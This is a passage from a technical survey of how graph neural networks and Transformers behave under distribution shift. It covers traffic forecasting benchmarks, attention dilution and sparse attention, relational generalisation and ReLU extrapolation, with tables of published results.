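| Randomly rewired graph, gate | 7.56 | 5.36 |
| Correlation graph, gate | 6.87 | 5.00 |

The gate computes how much of a node's own state to keep and how much to take from its neighbours. Using the electricity grid as the graph reduced the error by 15% with the gate but increased it by 49% without it. The correlation graph links each node to the five others whose changes correlate most strongly with its own, after subtracting the average change across all nodes.

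Random edges did about as well as the real road map and power grid, so most of the benefit of the given graphs did not depend on which nodes they connected. That benefit may have come from pooling information from any other nodes, or from the extra weights in the model. Maru and colleagues ran each model only three times, so a difference as small as that between 7.56 and 7.64 is weak evidence. The correlation graph's advantage on traffic is much larger.

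### What neighbours add to a forecast

Neighbouring sensors often rise and fall together, so a high correlation between them doesn't mean that one adds much to a forecast for the other. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, address this with a partial spatial correlation. They take the value of node *i* at time *t* and the weighted sum of its neighbours' values *τ* steps earlier. They predict both by linear regression from the node's own value at that earlier time, then correlate the parts that the regressions leave unexplained:

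$$\rho_i^{\text{psp}}(\tau)=\mathrm{Corr}\big(y^{(i)}_t-\hat y^{(i)}_t,\ \ \bar y^{(i)}_{t-\tau}-\hat{\bar y}^{(i)}_{t-\tau}\big)$$

Here *y* is the node's value, *ȳ* is the sum of its neighbours' values, and a hat marks a regression's prediction. Suppose a sensor's next value has a correlation of 0.9 with its current value and 0.8 with the sum of its neighbours' current values, and that the current value and the sum have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The partial spatial correlation is then only 0.15.

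Martin and colleagues applied this measure to six traffic datasets and three others: weekly chickenpox cases, weekly deliveries by the courier company PedalMe, and daily views of Wikipedia pages on mathematics. On all nine, values correlated more strongly with a node's own past than with its neighbours'. On the traffic data, the partial spatial correlation was fairly small but persisted over many time steps. The measure is only a rough guide to what neighbours add, because it removes the effect of just one earlier value. The node's other past values may already contain some of the information that seems to come from its neighbours. The measure also misses nonlinear effects and nodes more than one hop away.

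The strength of the links to neighbours also varied a lot between nodes. Martin and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the correlations across nodes by their typical size. On the traffic datasets, this ratio was between 0.46 and 0.71 for the partial spatial correlation, compared with 0.04 to 0.22 for correlations with a node's own past. Traffic sensors therefore differ more in how strongly they depend on their neighbours than in how strongly they depend on their own past. This variation is hard to capture with the same functions at every node.

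To see how much a GNN improves on forecasts made from a node's own past, they tuned simple linear baselines. AR(12) is an autoregressive model that predicts each sensor's readings from its last twelve five-minute readings, with separate weights for each sensor and each of the twelve steps ahead. It also uses Fourier terms, which are smooth repeating curves, to encode the time of day. The table shows the MAE averaged over the twelve steps. The first two datasets contain speeds and the other four contain vehicle counts.

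| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 27.79 | 31.54 | 22.42 |
| AR(12) + Fourier | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 22.01 | 24.52 | 17.90 |
| STID, no message passing | 3.12 | 1.56 | 15.33 | 18.35 | 19.61 | 14.21 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.59 | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
| Graph WaveNet + AR + Fourier | 3.06 | 1.60 | 14.38 | 18.46 | 20.21 | 13.95 |
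| D²STGNN, another GNN | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.63 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 14.10 |

Adding only the time of day to AR(12) closed about 60% of its gap to Graph WaveNet on the vehicle counts and about 30% on the speeds. The linear model's error was still 17–30% higher than Graph WaveNet's. Not all of this difference is due to neighbours, because Graph WaveNet is also nonlinear. STID, the per-sensor MLP, had a lower error than Graph WaveNet on four of the six datasets without using neighbours, although it also receives the day of the week.

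Martin and colleagues suspected that GNNs have trouble learning simple linear patterns specific to each node. They therefore gave Graph WaveNet the linear model's past errors and its next forecast, and trained the GNN to predict a correction. Compared with published results for plain Graph WaveNet, the error fell by 1–5% on the vehicle counts but rose slightly on the speeds. The smaller gains may reflect differences in training, since the two sets of results come from different experiments. The combined model was the best in the table on PEMS03 and PEMS08, but D²STGNN and STID both still did better than it on PEMS04 and PEMS07.

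Outside traffic, the neighbours' contribution is even less clear. On the chickenpox data, the recurrent GNN GConvGRU had an MSE of 0.779, against 0.827 for ARIMA, which extends autoregression with past errors and can model changes between values. Adding a yearly cycle reduced ARIMA's error to 0.728, below the GNN's. Correcting this forecast with GConvGRU gave 0.722, but an LSTM, a recurrent network without a graph, reached 0.713. On the Wikipedia data, Graph WaveNet had the lowest error, 0.431 against 0.470 for the best ARIMA model. On PedalMe, one GNN had half the error of most other models, but the dataset covers only 36 weeks, with about a tenth of them reserved for testing.

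### A network with known neighbour effects

On real data, nobody knows how much neighbours could improve a forecast. Martin and colleagues therefore also simulated a network of 50 nodes, each with three neighbours, using the equation

$$X_{i,t}=a_iX_{i,t-1}+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}X_{j,t-p}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The value *X* of node *i* at time *t* depends on its previous value, its neighbours' values *p* steps earlier and random noise *ε*. The weight *a*ᵢ sets how strongly the previous value affects the current one, *w*ᵢⱼ sets how much neighbour *j* contributes, and *λ* scales the neighbours' combined influence.

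They varied one feature of the network at a time, across ten levels. In one series of tests, the range of the nodes' own weights *a*ᵢ widened from about 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. In another, the weights of each node's three neighbours changed from equal shares to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In the last, the delay *p* rose from 1 to 10 steps.

Because they knew the equation, they could calculate the lowest possible error with and without information from neighbours. They scored each model by the share of this possible gain that it achieved over ARIMA:

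$$R=\frac{E_{\text{ARIMA}}-E_{\text{GNN}}}{E_{\text{own}}-\sigma^2}\times 100$$

Here *E*_ARIMA and *E*_GNN are the MSEs of the two models, *E*_own is the lowest MSE possible when predicting from only a node's own past, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise, which no model can predict. ARIMA scores 0, and a negative score means a larger error than ARIMA's. The table gives averages over the ten settings in each series.

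| Model | Own state | Nodes differ | Neighbour weights differ | Effects delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GCN | mixed | 61 | 72 | −133 |
| EvolveGCN-O | mixed | 64 | 73 | −138 |
| MPNN-LSTM | mixed | 59 | 68 | 20 |
| DCRNN | separate | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| AGCRN | separate | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| T-GCN, separate self pathway | separate | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| T-GCN, node-specific scaling | mixed | 90 | 75 | −134 |

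When neighbours affected a node after one step, T-GCN achieved 88% of the possible gain. With longer delays it fell far below ARIMA, as did A3T-GCN and both versions of EvolveGCN. All of these models apply one set of weights to the average of a node and its neighbours. With three equally weighted neighbours, a node at 10 whose neighbours average 20 and a node at 25 whose neighbours average 15 both give 17.5. When the delay is five steps, the forecast needs the node's latest value and its neighbours' values from five steps ago, but these models can use only the average of node and neighbours at each step.

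Martin and colleagues repaired this by giving T-GCN a separate self pathway, with one set of weights for the node's own input and another for its neighbours'. This added only 96 parameters and raised the model's average score with delayed effects from −133 to 84. It also improved the scores in the other two series. For differences between nodes, giving each node two parameters of its own to scale and shift its final state worked better. This raised the average from 61 to 90 but did not help with delayed effects. A separate pathway isn't sufficient, since AGCRN has one and was still worse than ARIMA on average in all three series.

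The simulation isolates these weaknesses well but favours ARIMA because the simulated process is linear. Its published settings also conflict with the scoring formula, which requires a stable process. With own weights averaging 0.5, neighbour weights that add up to 1 and the stated *λ* of 0.7, the values would grow without limit. The description mentions another coefficient for each node, which the equation omits. This may explain the discrepancy.

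### When locality is a sound assumption

Locality suits systems in which effects travel along known links and reach a node's neighbours before the node itself. In the stadium traffic example, if sensors report every five minutes and the drive from A to B takes ten, the crowd appears in A's readings two steps before it reaches B. One layer of message passing is enough to carry information from A to B, but the model needs separate weights for B's latest reading and A's earlier one. If both sensors only follow the same daily pattern, the edge adds little, and a GNN may even predict worse by using it.

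A practical way to test whether a graph's edges are useful is to compare a GNN on that graph with a well-tuned model that uses only each node's own past, and with the same GNN on a randomly rewired graph. If the GNN on the real graph outperforms neither, there is little reason to trust the edges when conditions change.

The forecasting benchmarks split a single dataset by time, so even a clear advantage in these tests would be evidence only for mild shifts. METR-LA, for example, covers four months of 2012, with the same 207 sensors throughout and the last 24 days held out for testing. Such a test cannot show whether the learned effects of neighbours would still hold after a road closure or in another city.

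## Global attention in Transformers

When predicting traffic at sensor B, a GNN can miss the stadium crowd at sensor A if its graph has no edge from A to B. A Transformer needs no edges, because it compares every pair of sensors. However, it gets worse at singling out one sensor as the number of sensors grows, and on standard traffic benchmarks its attention weights improve little on a plain average over all sensors.

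### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies the state *x*ᵢ of each item by three learned matrices, which gives the item a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_i=W_Kx_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vx_i$$

The similarity score of items *i* and *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, usually divided by the square root of their length *d*. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output for item *i* is the weighted average of all the values:

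$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_l\exp(e_{il})},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

In the earlier example with queues of 1, 0, 0 and 2 at sensors A to D, all three matrices were 1, so the score was the product of two queues and A's attention weight on D was 61%. If training had set *W*_K to −1 instead, A's weights would be 40% on each of the empty roads at B and C and only 5% on D. Training therefore determines which contents count as relevant. Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer then adds the result to the item's own state and applies a small MLP to each item separately.

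This design assumes that any item may matter to any other, however far apart they are, and that their contents are enough to determine how relevant one is to the other. It has no information about where the items are. In the four-sensor example, B and C had the same queue, so the Transformer gave both the same new state, 0.75, although B is next to the short queue at A and C is next to the long one at D. The GNN gave B and C different states. Listing the sensors in a different order would only reorder the Transformer's outputs.

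A positional encoding supplies the missing information, either as part of each item's input or as a change to the scores. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) compares several encodings for sequences. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. With a penalty of 0.5 per place, an item ten places away loses 5 points, so its weight is 1/148 of that of an equally similar item at distance zero. This restores a preference for nearby items, much like the locality of a GNN. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so scores rise and fall with distance. Graph Transformers use encodings that describe the graph, and some traffic Transformers learn a separate vector for each sensor.

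### Dilution as inputs grow

A softmax gives every item a positive weight, so each irrelevant item takes a little attention away from the relevant one. Suppose one item scores *g* points above all the others, which have equal scores. Among *n* items, its weight is

$$a=\frac{e^g}{e^g+n-1}$$

When one item's score exceeds each of the others by *g* = 5, its attention weight is 0.94 among 10 items, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. If a model were moved from a town with 50 sensors to a city with 1,000, the weight of the most relevant sensor would fall from 0.75 to 0.13, even if that sensor's score still exceeded the rest by 5. Keeping the weight at 0.94 among 1,000 items would require a gap of 9.7.

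In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this dilution is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than *δ*, every weight lies between *e*^(−*δ*)/*n* and *e*^*δ*/*n*, so all weights approach zero as *n* grows. A Transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary always has such a limit on its scores, because its layers are continuous functions and averages of bounded values stay bounded. The same reasoning applies to sensor readings that stay within a fixed range.

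The input size at which dilution causes errors depends on *δ*, so the theorem alone does not determine it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a file of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The spread averaged 5.69 across heads, with a maximum of 14.78. At this length, a head with the average spread can give any single token at most about 7% of its attention, while the head with the widest spread could still give one token more than 99%.

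In one test of how attention dilution affects accuracy, a model with a single attention head was trained on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Dilution may not explain all of this decline. The items always came from the same distribution, so the largest item in a larger set tends to be closer to the runners-up and harder to identify.

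Attention can also become too concentrated under shift. *SSA* (2025) shows that inputs of large magnitude can make a softmax put nearly all its weight on one item, whether or not it is relevant. In the four-sensor example, doubling every queue raises A's weight on D from 0.61 to 0.98, although the queues keep the same proportions. Many Transformers rescale their states before computing scores, which limits this effect.

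### Scaled and sparse attention

The simplest fix is to make the scores larger or the softmax sharper. Choosing only the top-scoring item does not work well in a trained model, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues instead sharpened the softmax by an amount that depended on how spread out the weights were. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. They describe the method as ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

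Another approach multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the number of items, *n*. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove for a simplified model that the right factor is log *n*. A much smaller factor leaves all items with nearly the same state, while a much larger one makes each item attend only to itself. But Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the top one, and that earlier results ranging from √(log *n*) to (log *n*)² are special cases. The number of close competitors differs between heads, which is why *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues against using one factor for all of them.

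Vasylenko and colleagues replaced the softmax with *α*-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to items whose scores fall below a threshold:

$$a_i=\big[(\alpha-1)e_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here []₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, and *τ* is the value that makes the weights add up to one. With *α* = 1.5, an item that leads all others by at least 2 points receives all the attention, whether there are 10 items or a million. A fixed threshold can exclude too many items, so the full method also learns how to scale the scores with length, separately for each head.

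Small Transformers were trained on sequences of length 64 and tested on longer ones. The tasks were to recall the value stored with a given key, and to copy, reverse or sort a sequence. The table shows the percentage of answers that were entirely correct.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Softmax, scores scaled with log *n* | Softmax over top 32 items | Adaptive *α*-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
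| Recall, 16 times longer | 99.5 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Recall, 1,024 times longer | 3.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| Copying, 64 times longer | 85.5 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Reversal, 2 times longer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Sorting, 4 times longer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |

The ordinary softmax was almost perfect at recall on sequences 16 times the training length, but failed completely at reversing sequences only twice the training length. The task therefore matters at least as much as the increase in length. Preventing dilution is also not enough for generalisation. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that a softmax over a fixed number of top-scoring items does not dilute, yet this method failed at recall at 16 times the training length.

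The adaptive method also helped a 420-million-parameter language model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. With this method, the model found a hidden passkey in texts of 16,000 tokens 97.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% with scaled scores and 0.8% with the ordinary softmax. On a harder version with 8,000 tokens, it succeeded only 25.4% of the time even with the adaptive method. For retrieval from a million tokens, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers both length-dependent scaling and selecting a shortlist of documents first.

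### Relations between unseen symbols

Attention also has an advantage under shift because it compares items, and a comparison can work for items that never appeared in training. For example, suppose a model must decide whether two symbols are the same. If it was trained on AA, BB, AB and BA, it should answer "same" for CC and "different" for CD, even though it has never seen C or D. To do so, it only needs to compare the two positions, which match in AA and CC but not in AB and CD.

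Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove that a Transformer can learn such rules from examples. The result covers any task in which the answer is a number that depends on a template, such as *αα* or *αβ*, and not on which symbols fill it. With probability at least 1 − *p* − exp(−*cN*), the error on unseen symbols is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{N}}+C\sqrt{\frac1\rho}$$

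where *N* is the number of examples, *c* and *C* are constants for the task and model, and *ρ* measures the diversity of the data. *ρ* is large when no symbol appears in more than a small share of the examples. A million examples with only a few symbols would therefore not guarantee a small error. The proof is for a very wide one-layer Transformer in which only the last layer learns and all other weights stay random.

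In experiments by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, Transformers needed many examples to learn even simple rules. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes matches between symbols easier to detect, reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. Transformers also failed to copy symbols they had never seen in training, although this task looks easier. The researchers prove that this failure occurs in models with large internal vectors and show that another trainable number per head corrects it.

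They also prove that an MLP cannot learn these rules when each symbol has its own input in each position. During training, the inputs for C and D are always zero, so nothing distinguishes C from D in the second position. The MLP's output, averaged over random starting weights, is therefore the same for CC and CD. If the correct answers are 1 and −1, the expected squared error is at least 1 on CC, CD or both, however long training lasts.

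Tong and Pehlevan (2024) show in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* that this proof depends on the input format. In practice, models usually first convert each symbol to a vector, in the same way at every position. Exchanging C and D then changes CC into DD, which has the same correct answer, so the contradiction disappears. They trained an MLP with four hidden layers on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. It did clearly better than chance when the full set had more than about 500 symbols, and was almost perfect above about 4,000.

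An MLP can make the comparison with only four hidden units. If *s* and *s*′ are the sums of the numbers in the two symbols' vectors, the units can compute

$$f=|s+s'|-r\,|s-s'|$$

For identical symbols, the second term is zero, so *f* is positive. For different symbols with random vectors, *f* is negative with probability (2/π) arctan *r*, or about 94% for *r* = 10. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), Tong and Pehlevan find that training produces this kind of solution when it substantially changes the network's internal representations. When the representations stay close to their random starting values, the MLP needs many more symbols.

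On some relational tasks, MLPs also generalised better than Transformers under shift. In one, Tong and Pehlevan showed each model five points on a circle and asked which was closest to a sixth. After training on circles of radius 1, the MLP remained accurate on circles of other sizes, while the Transformer quickly got worse. When they trained the models on points in clockwise order and tested them on shuffled points, neither did well. Transformers did better when the model had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The MLP failed once there were more than 26 examples, but the Transformer generally stayed close to the best possible error.

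These MLPs read all the items together, unlike per-node MLPs, which cannot compare two items. The experiments also used artificial tasks with an unlimited supply of new examples, which favours architectures with weaker inductive biases. Transformers needed somewhat less variety in the data than the MLPs did before they began to infer rules from the input. Attention is therefore not necessary for applying a relation to unseen symbols, but it may make this ability easier to learn when data are limited.

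### Attention and a plain average in traffic forecasting

In *Do We Really Need Adaptive Global Spatial Attention for Traffic Forecasting?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attention weights themselves contribute to traffic forecasting. They built one model and changed only the part that mixes information between sensors. The model first applies attention to each sensor's own past. Its inputs include traffic flow, the time of day and a learned vector for each sensor at each input step.

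The researchers compared four ways to set the weight *a*ᵢⱼ that sensor *i* gives to sensor *j*:

- With identity mixing, each sensor uses only its own state.
- With a local average, each sensor gives equal weight to all sensors up to five steps upstream or downstream.
- With a uniform average, each sensor gives a weight of 1/*N* to every one of the *N* sensors.
- With attention, the model computes the weights from the data, using four heads.

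The table shows the MAE on four sets of road sensors and two city grids, where the model predicts flows into and out of each area. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The grids have no road directions, so they have no local average.

| Dataset | Identity | Local average | Uniform average | Attention | Attention compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, 358 sensors | 14.76 | 14.52 | 14.26 | 14.39 | +0.9% |
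| PEMS04, 307 sensors | 18.32 | 18.21 | 18.13 | 18.12 | 0.0% |
| PEMS07, 883 sensors | 19.03 | 18.96 | 18.82 | 18.86 | +0.2% |
| PEMS08, 170 sensors | 13.35 | 13.34 | 13.37 | 13.33 | −0.3% |
| T-DRIVE, 1,024 areas | 17.73 | – | 16.73 | 16.94 | +1.3% |
| NYCTAXI, 75 areas | 13.02 | – | 12.66 | 12.46 | −1.6% |

Attention changed the MAE by between −1.58% and +1.26% relative to the uniform average, with no consistent advantage. On PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08, the differences were similar in size to the variation between training runs. The uniform average reduced the error by 1–6% compared with identity mixing on every dataset except PEMS08, and beat the local average on three of the four road datasets. These results fit the earlier finding that random edges worked about as well as a real road map, and suggest that much of the benefit of using other sensors comes from the overall level of traffic.

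The uniform average also required much less computation, because the model computes it once for all sensors instead of comparing every pair. On PEMS07, one pass through the training data took 127 seconds with the uniform average and 353 seconds with attention.

The result depends on the other inputs. When the model received only traffic flow, attention had a 0.3–2.3% lower MAE than the uniform average on all six datasets. With richer inputs, attention was no longer consistently better, and those inputs reduced the error far more than attention did. For example, removing the learned sensor vectors raised the uniform model's error by 9–34%. These vectors let the model memorise how each sensor usually behaves, which may leave less for attention to contribute.

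### The uniform background and the residual

To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues split the attention weights into a uniform part and a residual:

$$a_{ij}=\frac1N+\Delta_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\Delta_{ij}=0$$

In the four-sensor example, A's attention weights are 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.61. Subtracting the uniform weight of 0.25 leaves residuals of about −0.03, −0.17, −0.17 and +0.36. The uniform part contributes the average queue, 0.75, and the residual adds 0.70, giving the earlier weighted sum of 1.45. If every queue grew by 1 and the weights stayed the same, the uniform part would also grow by 1, but the residual part would not change. With fixed weights, the residual part depends only on differences between sensors, so it helps only if those differences contain information that improves the forecast.

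Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the residual by a factor *r* and trained a new model for each value, from 0 (uniform) to 1 (full attention). Every value above 0 reduced the error on NYCTAXI, by up to 1.28% at full attention, but increased it on PEMS03, by up to 1.71% at *r* = 0.5. On PEMS04, the error changed by less than 0.2%. Even at full attention, the weights were widely spread, with an entropy of 82–91% of the maximum on these three datasets.

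Attention models nevertheless relied heavily on their residuals once trained. Making their weights uniform without retraining raised the MAE by 20% on PEMS04, 44% on PEMS03 and 139% on NYCTAXI. A model trained with uniform weights from the start learned to forecast about as well as the original attention models, but in a different way. Adding sensors can also push attention weights towards uniform, so a trained attention model could lose accuracy on a larger network even though attention was not needed to do well on the original one. The experiment did not test this.

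Zhang and colleagues also did not test forecasts for a later year. They trained on the earlier part of each dataset and tested on the last fifth, which covers 12 to 20 days for the road sensors and at most 73 days for the grids, with the same sensors throughout. A uniform average would also barely change during a rare local event. If the crowd leaving the stadium adds 40 cars a minute at one of 300 sensors, the average flow rises by only 0.13 cars a minute. A model with attention could in principle pick out that sensor and predict the jam at B, but it would have to learn the link from relatively few stadium evenings.

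## Predicting beyond the range of the training data

Stadium evenings are rare, but several months of training data will contain a few. If a holiday queue is longer than any in those months, the model must extrapolate, or predict outside the range of its training data. MLPs with ReLU activations extrapolate in straight lines. GNNs contain MLPs and share this limitation, but they can still be accurate far outside the training range if their architecture or inputs supply the nonlinear part of the task.

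### Straight lines outside the training range

A ReLU MLP computes a piecewise linear function. Each hidden unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a linear function on the other, so the slope changes only where the input crosses a boundary. A finite network has finitely many boundaries, so any straight path away from the data eventually crosses its last boundary, and the network's output along the path is linear from there on.

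This argument does not determine how far away that point is. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU MLP trained by gradient descent with squared error becomes almost linear fairly soon. For any direction *v* from the origin, and any further step *h* in that direction,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\ \to\ \beta_v h\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here *t* is the distance already travelled, and the slope *β*ᵥ depends on the direction and the training data. The relative difference between the actual slope and *β*ᵥ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose weights hardly move during training (the neural tangent kernel regime). Jegelka notes that experiments with more general MLPs give similar results.

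For example, suppose an MLP learns *y* = *x*² from examples between −1 and 1. At *x* = 1, the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. If the MLP keeps that slope beyond *x* = 1, it predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at *x* = 3, where the correct value is 9. At *x* = 10, it predicts 19 instead of 100. More examples from between −1 and 1 would not correct these errors, because the MLP may already fit that range perfectly.

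Xu and colleagues tested MLPs with hyperbolic tangent, cosine and quadratic activations, and found that they extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Choosing the right activation therefore requires knowing roughly what the target function looks like. But a good match can still fail in a deeper network. With a quadratic activation, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well but a four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of *x*.

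Straight-line predictions are correct when the target function is linear and the lines have the right slopes. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer ReLU MLP approaches a linear target everywhere as the number of training examples grows, if those examples cover every direction from the origin. A linear model needs less coverage. For example, if the target is *y* = *x* and all the examples have positive *x*, a linear model can fit them only with *y* = *x*, but a ReLU MLP can also fit them perfectly with *y* = |*x*|, which is wrong for every negative *x*.

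With many inputs, the training data must include unusual combinations to cover every direction. If sensors A and B are always busy at the same time in the training data, it lacks the directions in which only one is busy, and the theorem no longer guarantees the right slopes for those cases.

### Supplying the nonlinear part

A GNN can avoid these errors when its structure matches the task. Take the problem of finding the shortest driving time from the stadium to every junction in a city. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeatedly updating each junction *u* from its neighbours *v*:

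$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in N(u)}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big]$$

In this formula, *d*ₖ(*u*) is the shortest time to *u* after *k* rounds, and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the driving time from *v* to *u*. If one neighbour is 3 minutes from the stadium and 4 minutes from *u*, and another is 5 minutes from the stadium and 1 minute from *u*, the new value is the smaller of 7 and 6. If heavy traffic makes every drive take ten times as long, the new value is the smaller of 70 and 60.

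A GNN layer also updates each node from its neighbours, so each layer can perform one round of the algorithm. If the layer takes the minimum over its messages, the MLP inside it only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the MLP's straight-line continuation correctly gives 50 + 10 = 60 even if no time in the training data was above 10 minutes. If the layer sums its messages, its MLPs have to learn to compute the minimum. They may approximate it well within the training range, but their straight-line continuation will usually be wrong outside it.

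Xu and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis they call linear algorithmic alignment: a network can extrapolate well if it could still reproduce the target function with each of its MLPs replaced by a linear function. Earlier theory about in-distribution accuracy required only that each MLP's function be easy to learn, so the function could be nonlinear. The hypothesis is proved only for one simple task, finding the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of neighbours that any node has.

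They tested the idea on three tasks. For maximum degree and shortest paths, they varied the readout, which combines the states of all nodes into one prediction. The test graphs differed from the training graphs in size, structure, edge weights and node features. In the third task, a GNN predicted the velocities of objects that attract one another by gravity, and the test used masses or distances that were not in the training data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the correct value.

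| Task and model | Within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree, sum readout | 6.5 | 70.6 |
| Maximum degree, maximum readout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path, sum readout | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Shortest path, minimum in messages and readout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gravity, original inputs | 1.2 | 11.0 (distances), 6.3 (masses) |
| Gravity, transformed inputs | 0.7 | 1.5 (distances), 1.1 (masses) |

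In the gravity task, the architecture stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The original inputs were each object's mass, position and velocity, from which the MLP had to learn the law of gravity. The transformed version gave each pair of objects the extra input

$$w_{vu}=m_v\,\frac{x_v-x_u}{\lVert x_v-x_u\rVert^3}$$

where *m* is mass and *x* is position. This adds no information, since the model could in principle compute it from the other inputs. But an object's acceleration is just a constant times the sum of these terms, so the remaining task is linear. Without the extra input, the model has to learn that doubling the distance reduces the pull to a quarter, and a straight line cannot continue that pattern.

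The differences are much larger outside the training range than within it, so an ordinary in-distribution test would greatly understate the advantage of the right design. However, the transformed inputs already contain most of Newton's law of gravity, and the built-in minimum is the hardest part of the shortest-path algorithm. These experiments show that building in known structure can make extrapolation work, but not that GNNs discover it on their own. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinearity often takes expert knowledge or a search over models.

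Such knowledge can be simple, though. A network can extrapolate multiplication if it takes logarithms first, because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*. In time series forecasting, NLinear subtracts the latest value from the input series. This can bring a series at a new level back into the training range, so the model does not have to extrapolate.

### Varied training graphs

Even with a suitable architecture, the training data must be varied. For maximum degree, Xu and colleagues prove that a wide one-layer GNN with a maximum readout learns the correct function if all nodes have the same features and the training graphs satisfy a condition on their degrees. The condition involves four numbers for each graph: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. No single linear relation among these numbers may hold in every training graph.

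Training on chains of nodes violates the condition, because every chain has a largest degree of 2 and a smallest degree of 1. In the experiment, a GNN trained on chains had an error of 94.5% on other graphs. The error was 6.4% after training on rings and 12.5% after training on graphs where every node has four neighbours, but almost zero after training on trees or general random graphs. Complete graphs, which link every pair of nodes, also violate the condition because their largest and smallest degrees are equal. But the error after training on them was only 0.1%, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

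The best training graphs depend on the task. For shortest paths, the error was 33.6% after training on chains, 8.9% on complete graphs and 0.0% on general graphs. A chain has only one route between any two nodes, so training on chains includes no examples of choosing between routes. Xu and colleagues suggest that GNNs trained on very sparse or very dense graphs learn degenerate solutions that work only on those graphs.

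### Message passing added at test time

Unlike finding shortest paths, most tasks on real graphs have no known algorithm. Message passing can still help with them, as it did when Yang and colleagues added it to a trained MLP on Cora. The table shows the same comparison on five more networks, with accuracy in per cent. The last column gives results for a GCN that used message passing during both training and testing.

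| Network | MLP | MLP with message passing added at test time | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, papers | 56.20 | 68.00 | 67.60 |
| Amazon Photo, products | 75.61 | 89.10 | 89.69 |
| Amazon Computers, products | 63.07 | 78.05 | 78.79 |
| Coauthor CS, researchers | 87.51 | 91.76 | 91.79 |
| Coauthor Physics, researchers | 85.09 | 91.35 | 91.22 |

The hybrid came within one percentage point of the GCN on all five networks. It did worse on the large citation network ogbn-arxiv, probably because the MLP could not fit the training labels as well from each paper's own features (its training loss was 1.59, compared with 1.05 for the GCN). Message passing at test time only partly made up for this.

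Adding message passing can also lower accuracy. On Flickr, a network of images, one version of it reduced the MLP's accuracy from 46.44% to 44.31%, and the GNN of the same design was also worse than the MLP, at 45.31%. Yang and colleagues found that on graphs with low homophily, too, the hybrid did worse than the MLP whenever the corresponding GNN did. The hybrid, like a GNN, therefore depends on how useful the edges are.

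To explain the benefit, Yang and colleagues extended the theorem on straight-line extrapolation to message passing. They considered a very wide two-layer network that averages each node with its neighbours before each layer. As the features of one node move far outside the training range and those of the other nodes stay fixed, the output again becomes linear. Its slope is

$$\beta_v\sum_{i\in N(0)\cup\{0\}}\frac{1}{D_0D_i}$$

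Node 0 is the test node, *N*(0) is the set of its neighbours, and *D*ᵢ is one more than the number of neighbours of node *i*. For the hybrid, *β*ᵥ is the slope of the original MLP. A GNN trained with message passing follows the same formula with its own value of *β*ᵥ.

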